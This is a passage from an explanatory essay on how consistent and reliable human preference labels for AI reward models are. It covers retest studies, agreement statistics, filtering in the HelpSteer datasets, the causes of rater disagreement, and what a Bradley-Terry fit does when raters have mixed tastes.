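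Both figures include differences that a careful rater ought to produce. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, people gave different scores to different answers. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. A robustness check with 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold, gives 54.9%. The 673 pairs of harm ratings come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those, Ghafouri and colleagues consider one prompt more harmful than the other. Their later analysis treats a gap of more than 15 points in the right direction as correct. About 106 pairs of ratings have such a gap, and all of them also count towards the 240.

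To isolate true repeats, they narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues read the cases and sorted them into four types:

- 25 (57%) were non-attitudes, meaning scores from people who had no opinion to express.
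- 14 (32%) were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One rater gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
- 4 (9%) were measurement artefacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt.
- 1 (2%) was a real but unsettled opinion.

These percentages describe only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, because the analysis excluded the rest, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate base rates. Kirk and colleagues had looked at identical answers in PRISM without selecting for disagreement. In their cases, a different set that also happened to number 44, the same person's scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8.

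That result is probably too favourable, because most of those duplicates came from related models and appeared together on one screen. But some of the inconsistent cases may also have appeared together. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, the rater sees two answers from the same model, which are sometimes identical. One inconsistent case, a reply about tips for "better investing your money", received scores of 100 and 50. That reply is unlikely to recur word for word in another conversation. If both copies were on one screen, the gap doesn't show that the rater's opinion changed over time. The rater may have ignored the second copy, or marked it down for being a copy.

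The sorting also depended partly on content. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, so greetings and thanks counted as non-attitudes almost by definition, and all 18 such cases were sorted that way. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those was classed as a non-attitude. The evidence that raters lack opinions is therefore strongest for small talk, although the paper is mainly about value-laden questions.

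Three of the seven prompt pairs rated for harm ask for the same thing in different words. Across 281 pairs of ratings, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, 16 to 30 points apart 12.5% of the time, and further apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On the four pairs with a real difference in harm, raters scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time.

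The averages show two different kinds of inconsistency. For two prompts about reverse-engineering software, 22.2% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the changes cancelled out. For the reactor prompts, 24.2% of raters changed by that much, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Raters shared that shift, and adding more of them would not remove it. (Whether it is an error depends on the two requests being equally harmful, which was one researcher's judgement.)

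### Do inconsistent raters change the majority verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. For this they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected from random sets of that rater's scores. Raters with below-median ratios, the more consistent ones, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive.

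The prompts within a theme differ, so this ratio does not measure whether a rater gives the same prompt the same score twice. A rater who distinguishes carefully between mild and severe requests gets a higher ratio than one who rates every request in the theme 100.

The ends of the scale could also produce part of the correlation. Suppose two raters would each repeat every score exactly. The stricter one would give five prompts 85, 95, 105, 115 and 125, but the scale stops at 100, so they record 85, 95, 100, 100 and 100, with a variance of 34. The other is 40 points more lenient and records 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85, with a variance of 200. The lenient rater looks far less consistent, though neither has made any error. Dividing by each rater's overall variance adjusts for how widely they use the scale, but not for a ceiling within one theme. In themes full of mild prompts, the floor at zero compresses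 the lenient rater's scores instead, so the net effect depends on where most of the scores lie.

The 18.6% is also hard to reconstruct. In the paper's appendix, a simulation with panels of five raters flips 17 prompts when only the consistent half of raters remains and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. The dataset has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be 11%. The two counts together would be 18.7%, which may be the source of the headline figure. Ghafouri and colleagues don't compare this with removing half the raters at random, which would also flip some close votes. Their result shows that majority labels depend on whether the panel is strict or lenient, but not that the raters they removed had no opinions. They leave open whether removing those raters would improve a reward model.

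### Failing to notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when their choices are misreported to them. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. In four of these trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had earlier demonstrated it with choices between photographs of faces.

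This experiment asked people to explain a choice while looking at one answer, whereas a retest asks them to choose again between two. Wu takes the result as a challenge to the assumption that raters have stable preferences, but someone who picks the same answer every time could still fail to mention the swap because they skimmed the page, trusted it or didn't want to complain. Catching every swap also wouldn't show that a person would make the same choice next week. Wu lists test-retest stability as a question for future work.

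The explanations suggest that many participants kept their original preferences. In 69 cases (34.5%), the participant described the answer they had originally chosen. In 42 (21%), they described the swapped answer, and in 71 (35.5%), the explanation was too vague to tell. AI models did most of this coding. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

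Ordinary annotation platforms record the first click and don't swap anything, so the 91% doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. The experiment is better evidence against using written explanations to check labels, because in at least a fifth of cases people defended an answer they had just turned down. Wu also cites earlier research in which people who had been misled about which face they chose tended to stick with the false choice when they chose again later. This suggests that preferences can be influenced, but only after a deception that raters don't normally encounter.

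### When ratings and choices conflict

Raters can also contradict themselves when the form of the question changes. Bansal, Dang and Grover, in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), collected ratings of individual answers and choices between the same answers. The preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the choices about 60% of the time. Not all of these disagreements are reversals, because a coarse scale produces ties, which conflict with any definite choice. Fine scales have the opposite problem of recording meaningless differences. Kirk and colleagues recommend treating two slider scores as tied unless they differ by more than a margin of 5 to 10 points.

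Part of the disagreement was systematic. People gave higher ratings to denser answers, but cared more about accuracy when they compared two answers directly. Models trained on comparisons beat models trained on ratings when the evaluation used comparisons, but not when it used ratings.

Psychologists have known of similar reversals since 1971, when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people about pairs of bets. Many chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the other bet. If slips were the cause, reversals in the other direction should have been about as common, but they were much rarer. A retest in one format would not reveal this problem, because ratings and choices could each be perfectly repeatable and still have different true scores. J would then depend on how the developer asks.

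### No opinion, or a noisy measure of one?

Political scientists have argued about unstable answers for decades. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 65% of people took the same side two years later, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is close to the 68% in the three-day study of AI answers.

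Converse compared the answers the same people gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960 when asked whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had been gradually changing, the correlation should have been weaker over the longer gap. Converse concluded that a minority had fixed opinions and everyone else answered as if by tossing a coin.

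Christopher Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), showed that the same pattern would also appear if everyone had a stable opinion and each answer added an independent error, because the correlation between answers still wouldn't depend on the gap between them. When Achen corrected for measurement error, most of the instability disappeared. The size of the error had little to do with people's education or interest in politics, so he blamed vague questions more than ignorant respondents. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, in *The Strength of Issues* (2008), averaged people's answers to many questions about the same broad issue. The averages were much more stable than single answers, and with enough questions they were nearly as stable as party loyalty.

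Averaging alone can't settle the dispute. Suppose answers to a single question correlate at 0.40 over time. If everyone has an opinion and some noise, then by the Spearman-Brown formula an average of ten such questions will correlate at 0.87. Suppose instead that 40% of people have firm views that determine all ten answers, and the rest answer by tossing coins. The average again correlates at 0.87, because the coin-tossers' averages bunch in the middle and the people with opinions supply most of the variation. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing whether instability is concentrated in particular people or particular questions, which is why Achen's finding about education matters. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly found that raters' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of their inconsistency, and saw no clear division into good and bad raters. This fits Achen's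 reading better than Converse's, but it relies on the same ratio of variances, which is a poor measure of consistency.

For preference data, the two readings imply different limits on how well a reward model can do. Suppose a rater repeats 74% of choices, ignoring ties. On Converse's reading, the rater might have a firm preference on 48% of pairs and choose at random on the other 52%. Even a reward model with perfect knowledge of the rater would then predict only 74% of choices. On Achen's reading, the rater might lean one way on every pair and choose the favoured answer 85% of the time, which also gives about 74% agreement on a retest (0.85² + 0.15²). The same model would then predict 85% of choices.

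*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* says its reward model's accuracy of 72.8% approaches the retest agreement of 73.9%. If the unstable choices were coin tosses, the model has almost no room to improve, but if they were noisy measurements of real preferences, it could improve by up to 12 percentage points. Two judgements per pair can't distinguish these explanations, but ten could. If raters were tossing a coin on half the pairs, they would make the same choice all ten times on the other half and split roughly evenly on the coin-toss pairs. If they instead had an equally strong lean on every pair, they would mostly make the same choice eight or nine times out of ten.

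The readings also suggest different ways to spend a labelling budget. If raters have no opinion about a pair, asking them again is a waste, and a developer should offer a "no preference" button and collect labels on other pairs. If they have opinions that the task measures badly, clearer instructions and more judgements will both help.

Fair coin tosses do limited damage to a reward model in either case. Suppose 90% of people with an opinion prefer answer A, but half of all labels are tosses. A then wins 70% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.8, but A still comes out ahead. The greater danger is that many raters without a settled view may lean in the same direction, for example by choosing the longer answer or reacting to an alarming word. Converse's coin tosses and Achen's independent errors don't allow for this, but the constructed preferences that Ghafouri and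 colleagues describe do. If the 15-point gap between the two reactor prompts is an example, adding a thousand raters would not remove it.

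## How often different raters agree

A comparison between two raters counts their lasting personal tastes (D) as error, along with their passing slips (e), while a retest counts only the slips. Developers report agreement between raters far more often than retest results, but they use several statistics, so the same percentage can mean very different things in two papers.

### Four measures of agreement

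Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but guessing also produces agreement. Two raters who choose between A and B by tossing a coin will agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *PaperArena* (2025), a benchmark that uses kappa to check its graders, works from the observed agreement p_o and the chance agreement p_e, which depends on how often each rater uses each label:

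κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If both raters choose A half the time, p_e is 0.50. Agreement of 63% then gives a kappa of 0.13 / 0.50, or 0.26.

Under the normal model, the same 63% agreement corresponds to a reliability, r, of 0.40. This is higher than kappa because r is the estimated correlation between the raters' underlying leans, while kappa, for balanced two-way labels, is the correlation between the recorded labels. A label records only the direction of a lean, so if two raters both find a pair almost equal, a tiny difference can give them opposite labels, which counts as a full disagreement in kappa. Under the normal model, κ = (2/π) · arcsin(r), which is always below r when r is between 0 and 1.

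The 0.40 figure depends on the assumption that leans vary smoothly. Suppose instead that raters always agree on 26% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They would still match 63% of the time (26% plus half of 74%), but there would be no hidden leans to recover, and the right figure would be 0.26.

Kappa can also be low because one label is rare. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters checked AI agents' answers for omissions. They agreed on 75.8% of the labels, but kappa was 0.12. They had marked only 16.5% of answers as omitting something, so they would have agreed 72% of the time by chance (0.835² + 0.165²). In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), one person accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was zero. With almost no exceptions in the data, it was impossible to tell whether the raters would recognise one. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient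 that is less sensitive to rare labels, can be much higher than kappa on the same data. When scientists checked whether review comments on research papers were correct, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found 85.8% agreement, a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. Preference labels mostly avoid the problem, because the order of the two answers is arbitrary and each position wins about half the time.

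Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of raters, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are bigger than others. With two raters it is usually close to kappa. For example, *RideWay* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.658 and an alpha of 0.663 for the same 23 pairs. (Raw agreement was 78.3%, but with so few pairs the 95% interval runs from 58% to 90%.)

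The intraclass correlation estimates the reliability of numerical scores directly, as the share of their variance that comes from differences between the things being scored. Some versions give the reliability of a single rater's scores, and others give the reliability of the average of several raters' scores. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of essay scoring, reports values from 0.586 to 0.957 for averages. If three raters scored each essay, the Spearman-Brown formula would give a single-rater reliability of 0.32 for the lowest of these values.

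### What developers have reported

OpenAI's early papers report similar rates of agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two labellers comparing summaries of Reddit posts agreed 72% of the time, and two researchers agreed 73% of the time. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time on a much wider range of prompts. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, reports 73% agreement.

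Anthropic's well-known figure of about 63%, from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), measures agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers, not between two crowdworkers. The implied correlation of 0.40 therefore depends on the reliability of the researchers, the reliability of the crowdworkers, and the correlation between the two groups' average opinions. If the groups wanted somewhat different things, crowdworkers could agree with each other more than 63% of the time. The figure also rests on about 320 examples, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

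*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) also reports 63% agreement. It had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbots' answers to 80 questions. They could declare a tie, so random guessing would give 33% agreement instead of 50%. Without the ties, they agreed 81% of the time.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports 66% agreement and *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 67%, but both compare one rater with the majority of three others. A majority is less noisy than an individual, so under the normal model, 66% agreement with a majority of three corresponds to about 63% between two individuals.

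Recent figures come mostly from evaluations. According to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of professional work from their own occupations, often spending over an hour on a comparison, and agreed 71% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people compared the persuasiveness of arguments and agreed 56% of the time. *SocialArena* (2026) gave three raters four labels to choose from. All three matched on 39% of items and exactly two matched on 53%, so a random pair of raters would agree 57% of the time.

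| Source | Who agreed with whom | Task | Ties | Raters | Agreement | Implied single-rater reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two labellers | Summaries | Dropped | At least 21 | 72% | 0.64 |
| Same | Two researchers | Summaries | Dropped | Not stated | 73% | 0.66 |
| *WebGPT* | Two contractors | Researched answers | Half credit | 56 | 73% | About 0.66 |
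| InstructGPT | Two training contractors | General prompts | Not stated | About 40 | 72.6% | 0.65 |
| InstructGPT | Two contractors who supplied no training data | General prompts | Not stated | Not stated | 77.3% | 0.76 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Researcher and crowdworker | Conversations | No tie option; weakest preferences dropped | Not stated | 63% | 0.40, across groups |
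| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* | Two raters, first turn | Chatbot questions | Dropped | 58 | 81% | 0.83, too high |
| Same | Two raters, first turn | Chatbot questions | Kept | 58 | 63% | Formula doesn't apply |
| *AlpacaFarm* | One rater and majority of three | Instructions | Not allowed | 16 | 66% | About 0.40 |
| Lyu and colleagues | One rater and majority of three | 11 types of task | Allowed (4.9%) | 16 | 67.0% | About 0.42 |
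| *GDPval* | Two occupational experts | Professional work | Not stated | Not stated | 71% | 0.61 if no ties |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Two raters | Persuasiveness | Not stated | n = 288 | 56.0% | 0.19 if no ties |
| *PrivacyAlign* | Two raters | Privacy in agents' answers | Not stated | Not stated | 78.1% | Not convertible |
| *SocialArena* | Two of three raters | Social intelligence | Four labels | 3 | 57% | Not convertible |

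The last column is calculated from the normal model. *PrivacyAlign* gives a kappa of 0.606 for its preferences, which implies 44% chance agreement. Two equally common options would give 50%, so raters probably had a third option, and the two-choice formula doesn't apply. Ziegler and colleagues report 44% and 38% agreement between an author and a labeller on two tasks, but both tasks involved picking the best of several answers, so these figures can't be converted either.

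Most of the agreement percentages for general-purpose answers that can be converted to a reliability imply a value between 0.40 and 0.66. One rater's judgement would then correlate with C at 0.63 to 0.81. Several of these percentages are higher than the 68% of choices that people repeated after three days in the ChatGPT study. Within a single dataset, raters can't on average agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves, so the gap must reflect differences between the studies, including how hard their pairs were.

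### Easy pairs raise agreement

Equally careful raters agree more often when the true differences between answers are larger. Suppose that raters' errors have 1.5 times the variance of the true differences. Reliability is then 1 / 2.5, or 0.40, and two raters agree 63% of the time. If the same raters judge pairs whose true differences are twice as large, the true variance quadruples, reliability rises to 4 / 5.5, or 0.73, and agreement rises to 76%. If the true differences are half their original size, agreement falls to 55%.

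In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, two researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries were varied samples from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when they compared a sample from a weaker model with the human reference. The formula converts these rates to reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.81, a wider gap than the one between most projects in the table.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at the same summaries and argue that agreement depends heavily on this gap in quality. For one pair, 22 raters split evenly between two reasonable ways of asking about a road trip. For another, the vote was 22 to 0 because one summary was clear and the other was muddled. Pairs that are close in quality can still be worth labelling, since a developer learns little from being told that a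 muddled summary is bad.

Raters don't always agree more often when the gap between two items is larger, at least when an AI model estimates the gap. The raters in *STATe-of-Thoughts* agreed on 58% of the pairs that an AI judge had scored as close, 52% of those in the middle and 58% of those far apart. The AI judge's scale may not match what people find persuasive, or people may not share a standard of persuasiveness.

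Dropping ties is another way to select easy pairs. In the MT-Bench comparison, 479 of 721 votes involved no tie, and agreement on those was 81%. The published percentages imply agreement of about 27% on the other 242. The 81% therefore describes pairs on which both people had a definite preference. We can estimate how often they would agree if they always had to choose if we assume that leans follow the normal model and that raters declare a tie when a lean is close to zero. A reliability of about 0.64 then reproduces both the share of votes without ties and the 81%, and implies 72% agreement under forced choice, almost exactly the rate among OpenAI's labellers. The fit is rough, because it predicts fewer shared ties than the data contain, but it suggests that dropping ties explains most of the MT-Bench raters' apparent advantage. Dropping ties makes an even bigger difference in *SeaExam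 and SeaBench* (2025), where it raises agreement between GPT-4o and human raters from 64.9% to 91.3%.

Because agreement depends on difficulty, it may also fall as models improve. If most answers are good, the true differences between them are smaller, so the same amount of rater error matters more. Anthropic's reward model, trained on data from all stages of the project, picked the preferred answer in 74% of pairs from the earliest model, 70% of pairs in which a reward model had pre-selected the answers, and 67% of pairs from models trained with reinforcement learning. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* attributes this decline to better answers being harder to tell apart. The decline is indirect evidence about agreement between people, because the reward model could have become worse at predicting raters' choices even if raters agreed just as often.

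### Training, expertise and subject matter

Expertise raises agreement less than one might expect. The summarisation researchers, who wrote the instructions, agreed with each other about as often as their labellers did. GDPval's occupational experts agreed 71% of the time, which is in the same range. Experts may notice more errors, but they also have more considerations to weigh.

The effect of screening is hard to isolate. InstructGPT's developers used a screening test to choose their training contractors, then hired others from the same vendors without one. The unscreened contractors agreed with each other more often (77.3% vs. 72.6%), but the two groups may have judged different answers, so this is weak evidence against screening. *AlpacaFarm* kept only the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the authors more than 70% of the time. That can remove careless people, but it also removes careful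 people with different tastes. The average opinion C then reflects only people who judge like the authors.

Discussion has a much larger effect. The summarisation researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed the comparisons. Some of the increase surely came from noticing things they had missed, but their judgements were no longer independent, so the 95% can't be converted to a reliability. An AI model's opinion can also influence raters. When MT-Bench raters disagreed with GPT-4 and saw its judgement, they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases.

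Averaging keeps the judgements independent. In the summarisation data, using the majority vote of three labellers instead of one labeller's judgement raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The normal model would predict about 75% if labellers and researchers were interchangeable and their errors independent. Much of the disagreement between a single labeller and the researchers therefore seems to have been noise that differed between labellers.

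Agreement depends on the subject matter. Lyu and colleagues found the lowest agreement on open questions (59.5%) and the highest on reasoning about numerical data (74.3%). If we ignore their few ties, these rates imply reliabilities of about 0.22 and 0.62. Lyu and colleagues suggest that open-ended answers differ in content, detail and tone at once, and that people weigh these differently.

Narrower questions can nearly eliminate disagreement. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, people marked individual criteria as pass or fail and agreed 99.8% of the time (kappa 0.996). In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three raters compared answers along four fixed dimensions, and all gave the same label on 70 of 100 items. But a checklist fixes in advance how much each quality matters, which people often disagree about, so raters who agree on whether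 an answer meets the criteria may still disagree about which criteria to use.

### Filtering before publication

The highest agreement coefficients in published preference data come from Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. They are quadratically weighted kappas, which penalise each disagreement by the square of its size. If raters use the scale in the same way, this kappa equals the correlation between two raters' scores, so a kappa computed before any filtering can estimate the reliability of a single rater.

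The original ratings in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) came from about 1,000 people hired to score answers from 1 to 5. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five raters compared each pair of answers on a six-step scale with no ties. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to science, code and other languages, with more than 6,400 raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the individual labels in HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, including labels that filtering had removed.

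| Labels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2* helpfulness ratings, initial | 0.465 |
| Same, after clearer guidelines, removal of outliers and checks | 0.706 |
| Same, after dropping disputed answers | 0.791 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raw | 0.489 |
| Same, three most similar labels, disputed pairs dropped | 0.843 |
| Same, near-ties also dropped | 0.878 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, filtered | 0.890 |
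| HelpSteer2, all labels, from Zhang and colleagues | 0.389 |
| MultiPref, all labels, from Zhang and colleagues | 0.268 |

Part of the rise in agreement on the helpfulness ratings may be a real improvement, because the team clarified how raters should treat unclear prompts and other edge cases. But at the same stage, the team also discarded raters who often disagreed with others and kept only the three most similar labels for each answer. By the end, filtering had removed about half of all annotations. The rise in agreement on the comparisons, from 0.489 to 0.843, is easier to interpret because it came entirely from choosing which existing labels to keep.

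This sort of filter can produce agreement even when raters choose at random. Suppose five raters each choose between A and B by tossing a coin. At least three of them must match, so keeping the three most similar labels produces perfect agreement on every pair. A six-step scale weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

A developer buying one label per pair should therefore expect a reliability near 0.49 from raters like these, not 0.88. Averaging three unselected labels would raise it to about 0.74 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Filtering may still produce better labels than averaging if the outliers are mostly careless raters. We can't judge this from the final kappa, because it would rise in the same way if the filter had removed thoughtful raters who held minority views.

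AI models can also act as the filter. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) kept only pairs of grammar corrections on which three AI votes were unanimous. Four people then judged 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones, and agreed with each other more on the kept pairs. When the people reached a consensus, it matched the AI label 77.4% of the time for kept pairs and 57.9% for discarded ones. The filtered labels were cleaner, at least partly because the kept pairs were easier to judge.

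### Why raters disagree

To find out what raters disagree about, Zhang and colleagues also looked at diverging pairs, where raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one preference was more than slight. These made up 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These shares can't be compared with the disagreement rate between two people, because more raters mean more chances for someone to dissent. With a reliability of 0.64, two raters would disagree on 28% of pairs, but a panel of four (the number in MultiPref) would not be unanimous on about 50%. A stricter definition, which requires strong preferences on both sides, covers 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

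Researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes of divergence, in four groups. Three of them then sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, agreeing with a kappa of just under 0.6.

| Group | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
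| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. An example of an unclear prompt is a request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model described itself as a server, while the other answer displayed a command prompt.

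Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater errors. Their reading of the pairs makes this plausible, but their method can't establish it. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the AI's answers, which raters may miss or judge differently. The table has no category for a rater who skimmed the text or clicked the wrong button, so a careless vote on a long and a short answer would probably count as a dispute about length. The study also leaves out slight preferences, which removes many of the pairs where a rater's mistake is most likely to change the outcome.

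Other researchers do count rater error as a source of disagreement. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works and divide the sources into the data, the task and the rater, marking each as systematic or random. They describe an earlier scheme for offensive language, by Sandri and colleagues, that has sloppy labelling as one of four categories, though subjectivity was still the main cause of disagreement. Xu and Jurgens also cite a study of four language tasks in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time, which is too often to treat slips as a minor problem.

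*From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a paper on disagreement among legal annotators, summarizes earlier work by Basile and colleagues. The summary separates a rater's opinions from changes in the rater's state of mind over time. These correspond closely to D and e. A single disputed pair isn't enough to tell them apart. But if one person rejects long answers in forty of fifty pairs while other raters are evenly split, a lasting taste is a much better explanation than a changing state of mind.

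## Separating rater differences from response quality

Generalizability theory extends this reasoning from one rater to a whole dataset. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for tests whose scores depend on several things, such as the questions, the examiner and the day. It divides the variance of the scores among these sources. With preference data, a developer can use it to estimate how much of the variance comes from the responses and how much from the raters.

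### Six sources of variation

Suppose raters score several responses to each of many prompts. Each score is a sum:

score = overall average + prompt + response + rater + (prompt × rater) + (response × rater) + residual

Every term after the overall average has a mean of zero and is uncorrelated with the others, so the variance of the scores is the sum of six variance components.

| Component | Example | What the data must contain |
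|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Answers to easy prompts score higher | Many prompts, several responses to each |
| Response | One answer explains the sky better than another | At least two raters per response |
| Rater | One rater is harsher on everything | Raters who judge some of the same responses |
| Prompt × rater | A nurse is harsher on medical prompts | Pairs of raters who judge several responses to the same prompt |
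| Response × rater | One rater dislikes this answer's bullet points | The same rater judging the same response more than once |
| Residual | The rater skimmed a paragraph | The same rater judging the same response more than once |

In the earlier notation, the response component is the variance of C within a prompt, the three components that involve a rater make up D, and the residual is e.

If each rater scores each response only once, the response × rater component can't be separated from the residual, because an unusual taste and a slip both produce a single odd score. In a simulation, the Stanford AIMS Lab found that single trials badly inflate the estimated interaction, and that only repeated trials correct it. With only one label per response, the response component can't be separated from the other two either. Tastes that recur across responses, such as a dislike of long answers, can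 still be detected without repeated ratings.

When one rater compares two responses to the same prompt, the prompt, rater and prompt × rater terms are the same for both responses and cancel, leaving quality, taste and slips. Suppose their variances are 4, 2 and 4. Two raters' judgements would then correlate at 0.40 (4/10), and one rater's repeated judgements at 0.60 (6/10).

### Whether a difference in taste is an error

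Which differences count as errors depends on what the developer wants to measure. If the developer wants the population's average opinion, the signal variance is 4 and differences in taste are noise. Averaging one judgement from each of five raters divides the variance from both taste and slips by five, so the reliability is 4 / (4 + 0.4 + 0.8), or 0.77. Averaging five judgements from the same rater divides only the variance from slips, so the reliability is 4 / (4 + 2 + 0.8), or 0.59.

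If the developer instead wants to know what one user prefers, that user's taste is part of the signal. The same five judgements by one person now have a reliability of 6/6.8, or 0.88. A single judgement by the user correlates at 0.77 with the user's own lasting preferences, while the average of five strangers' judgements correlates at 0.72. Averaging judgements from 14 strangers gives a higher correlation than the user's single judgement, but adding more strangers can never raise it above 0.82.

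One reason to treat raters' tastes as noise is that a developer who trains one model for everyone needs one ordering of the answers, and that ordering shouldn't depend on whether a rater who hates bullet points happened to judge a given pair. But users have tastes too, so there is also a case for treating raters' tastes as signal. If half of users want a short answer and the other half want a detailed one, the two answers may be rated equally good on average, even though no user thinks they are.

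Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that whether to preserve rater disagreement or treat it as error should depend on the task. If raters are counting how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means that somebody miscounted. If they are identifying sexist or political language, they have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, and Kraus and Kroll would preserve the disagreement. Image labelling falls in between, because a picture can be ambiguous. They also argue that some responses to subjective tasks are less informative than others, because raters still get tired and misread instructions.

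Forcing raters to agree can make a subjective measure worse. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who wanted raters to classify television violence consistently. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. For chatbots, a single policy on rater agreement is unlikely to be right for a whole dataset, because it can contain both arithmetic questions and requests for relationship advice.

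### What a Bradley-Terry fit does with mixed tastes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model isn't guaranteed to converge on the average opinion C, even with unlimited labels from many people. They consider labels that depend on something the model can't see, such as who the rater was. If the data contain unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs, and the model can give each answer any score, then a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the other answers. This matches the voting rule of the same name.

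With the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate, apart from a small correction for regularisation. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so answers with higher average win rates must have higher scores.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. Answer B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%. The fit puts B first, although most raters prefer A to B. If the developer removes C from the data, A comes first.

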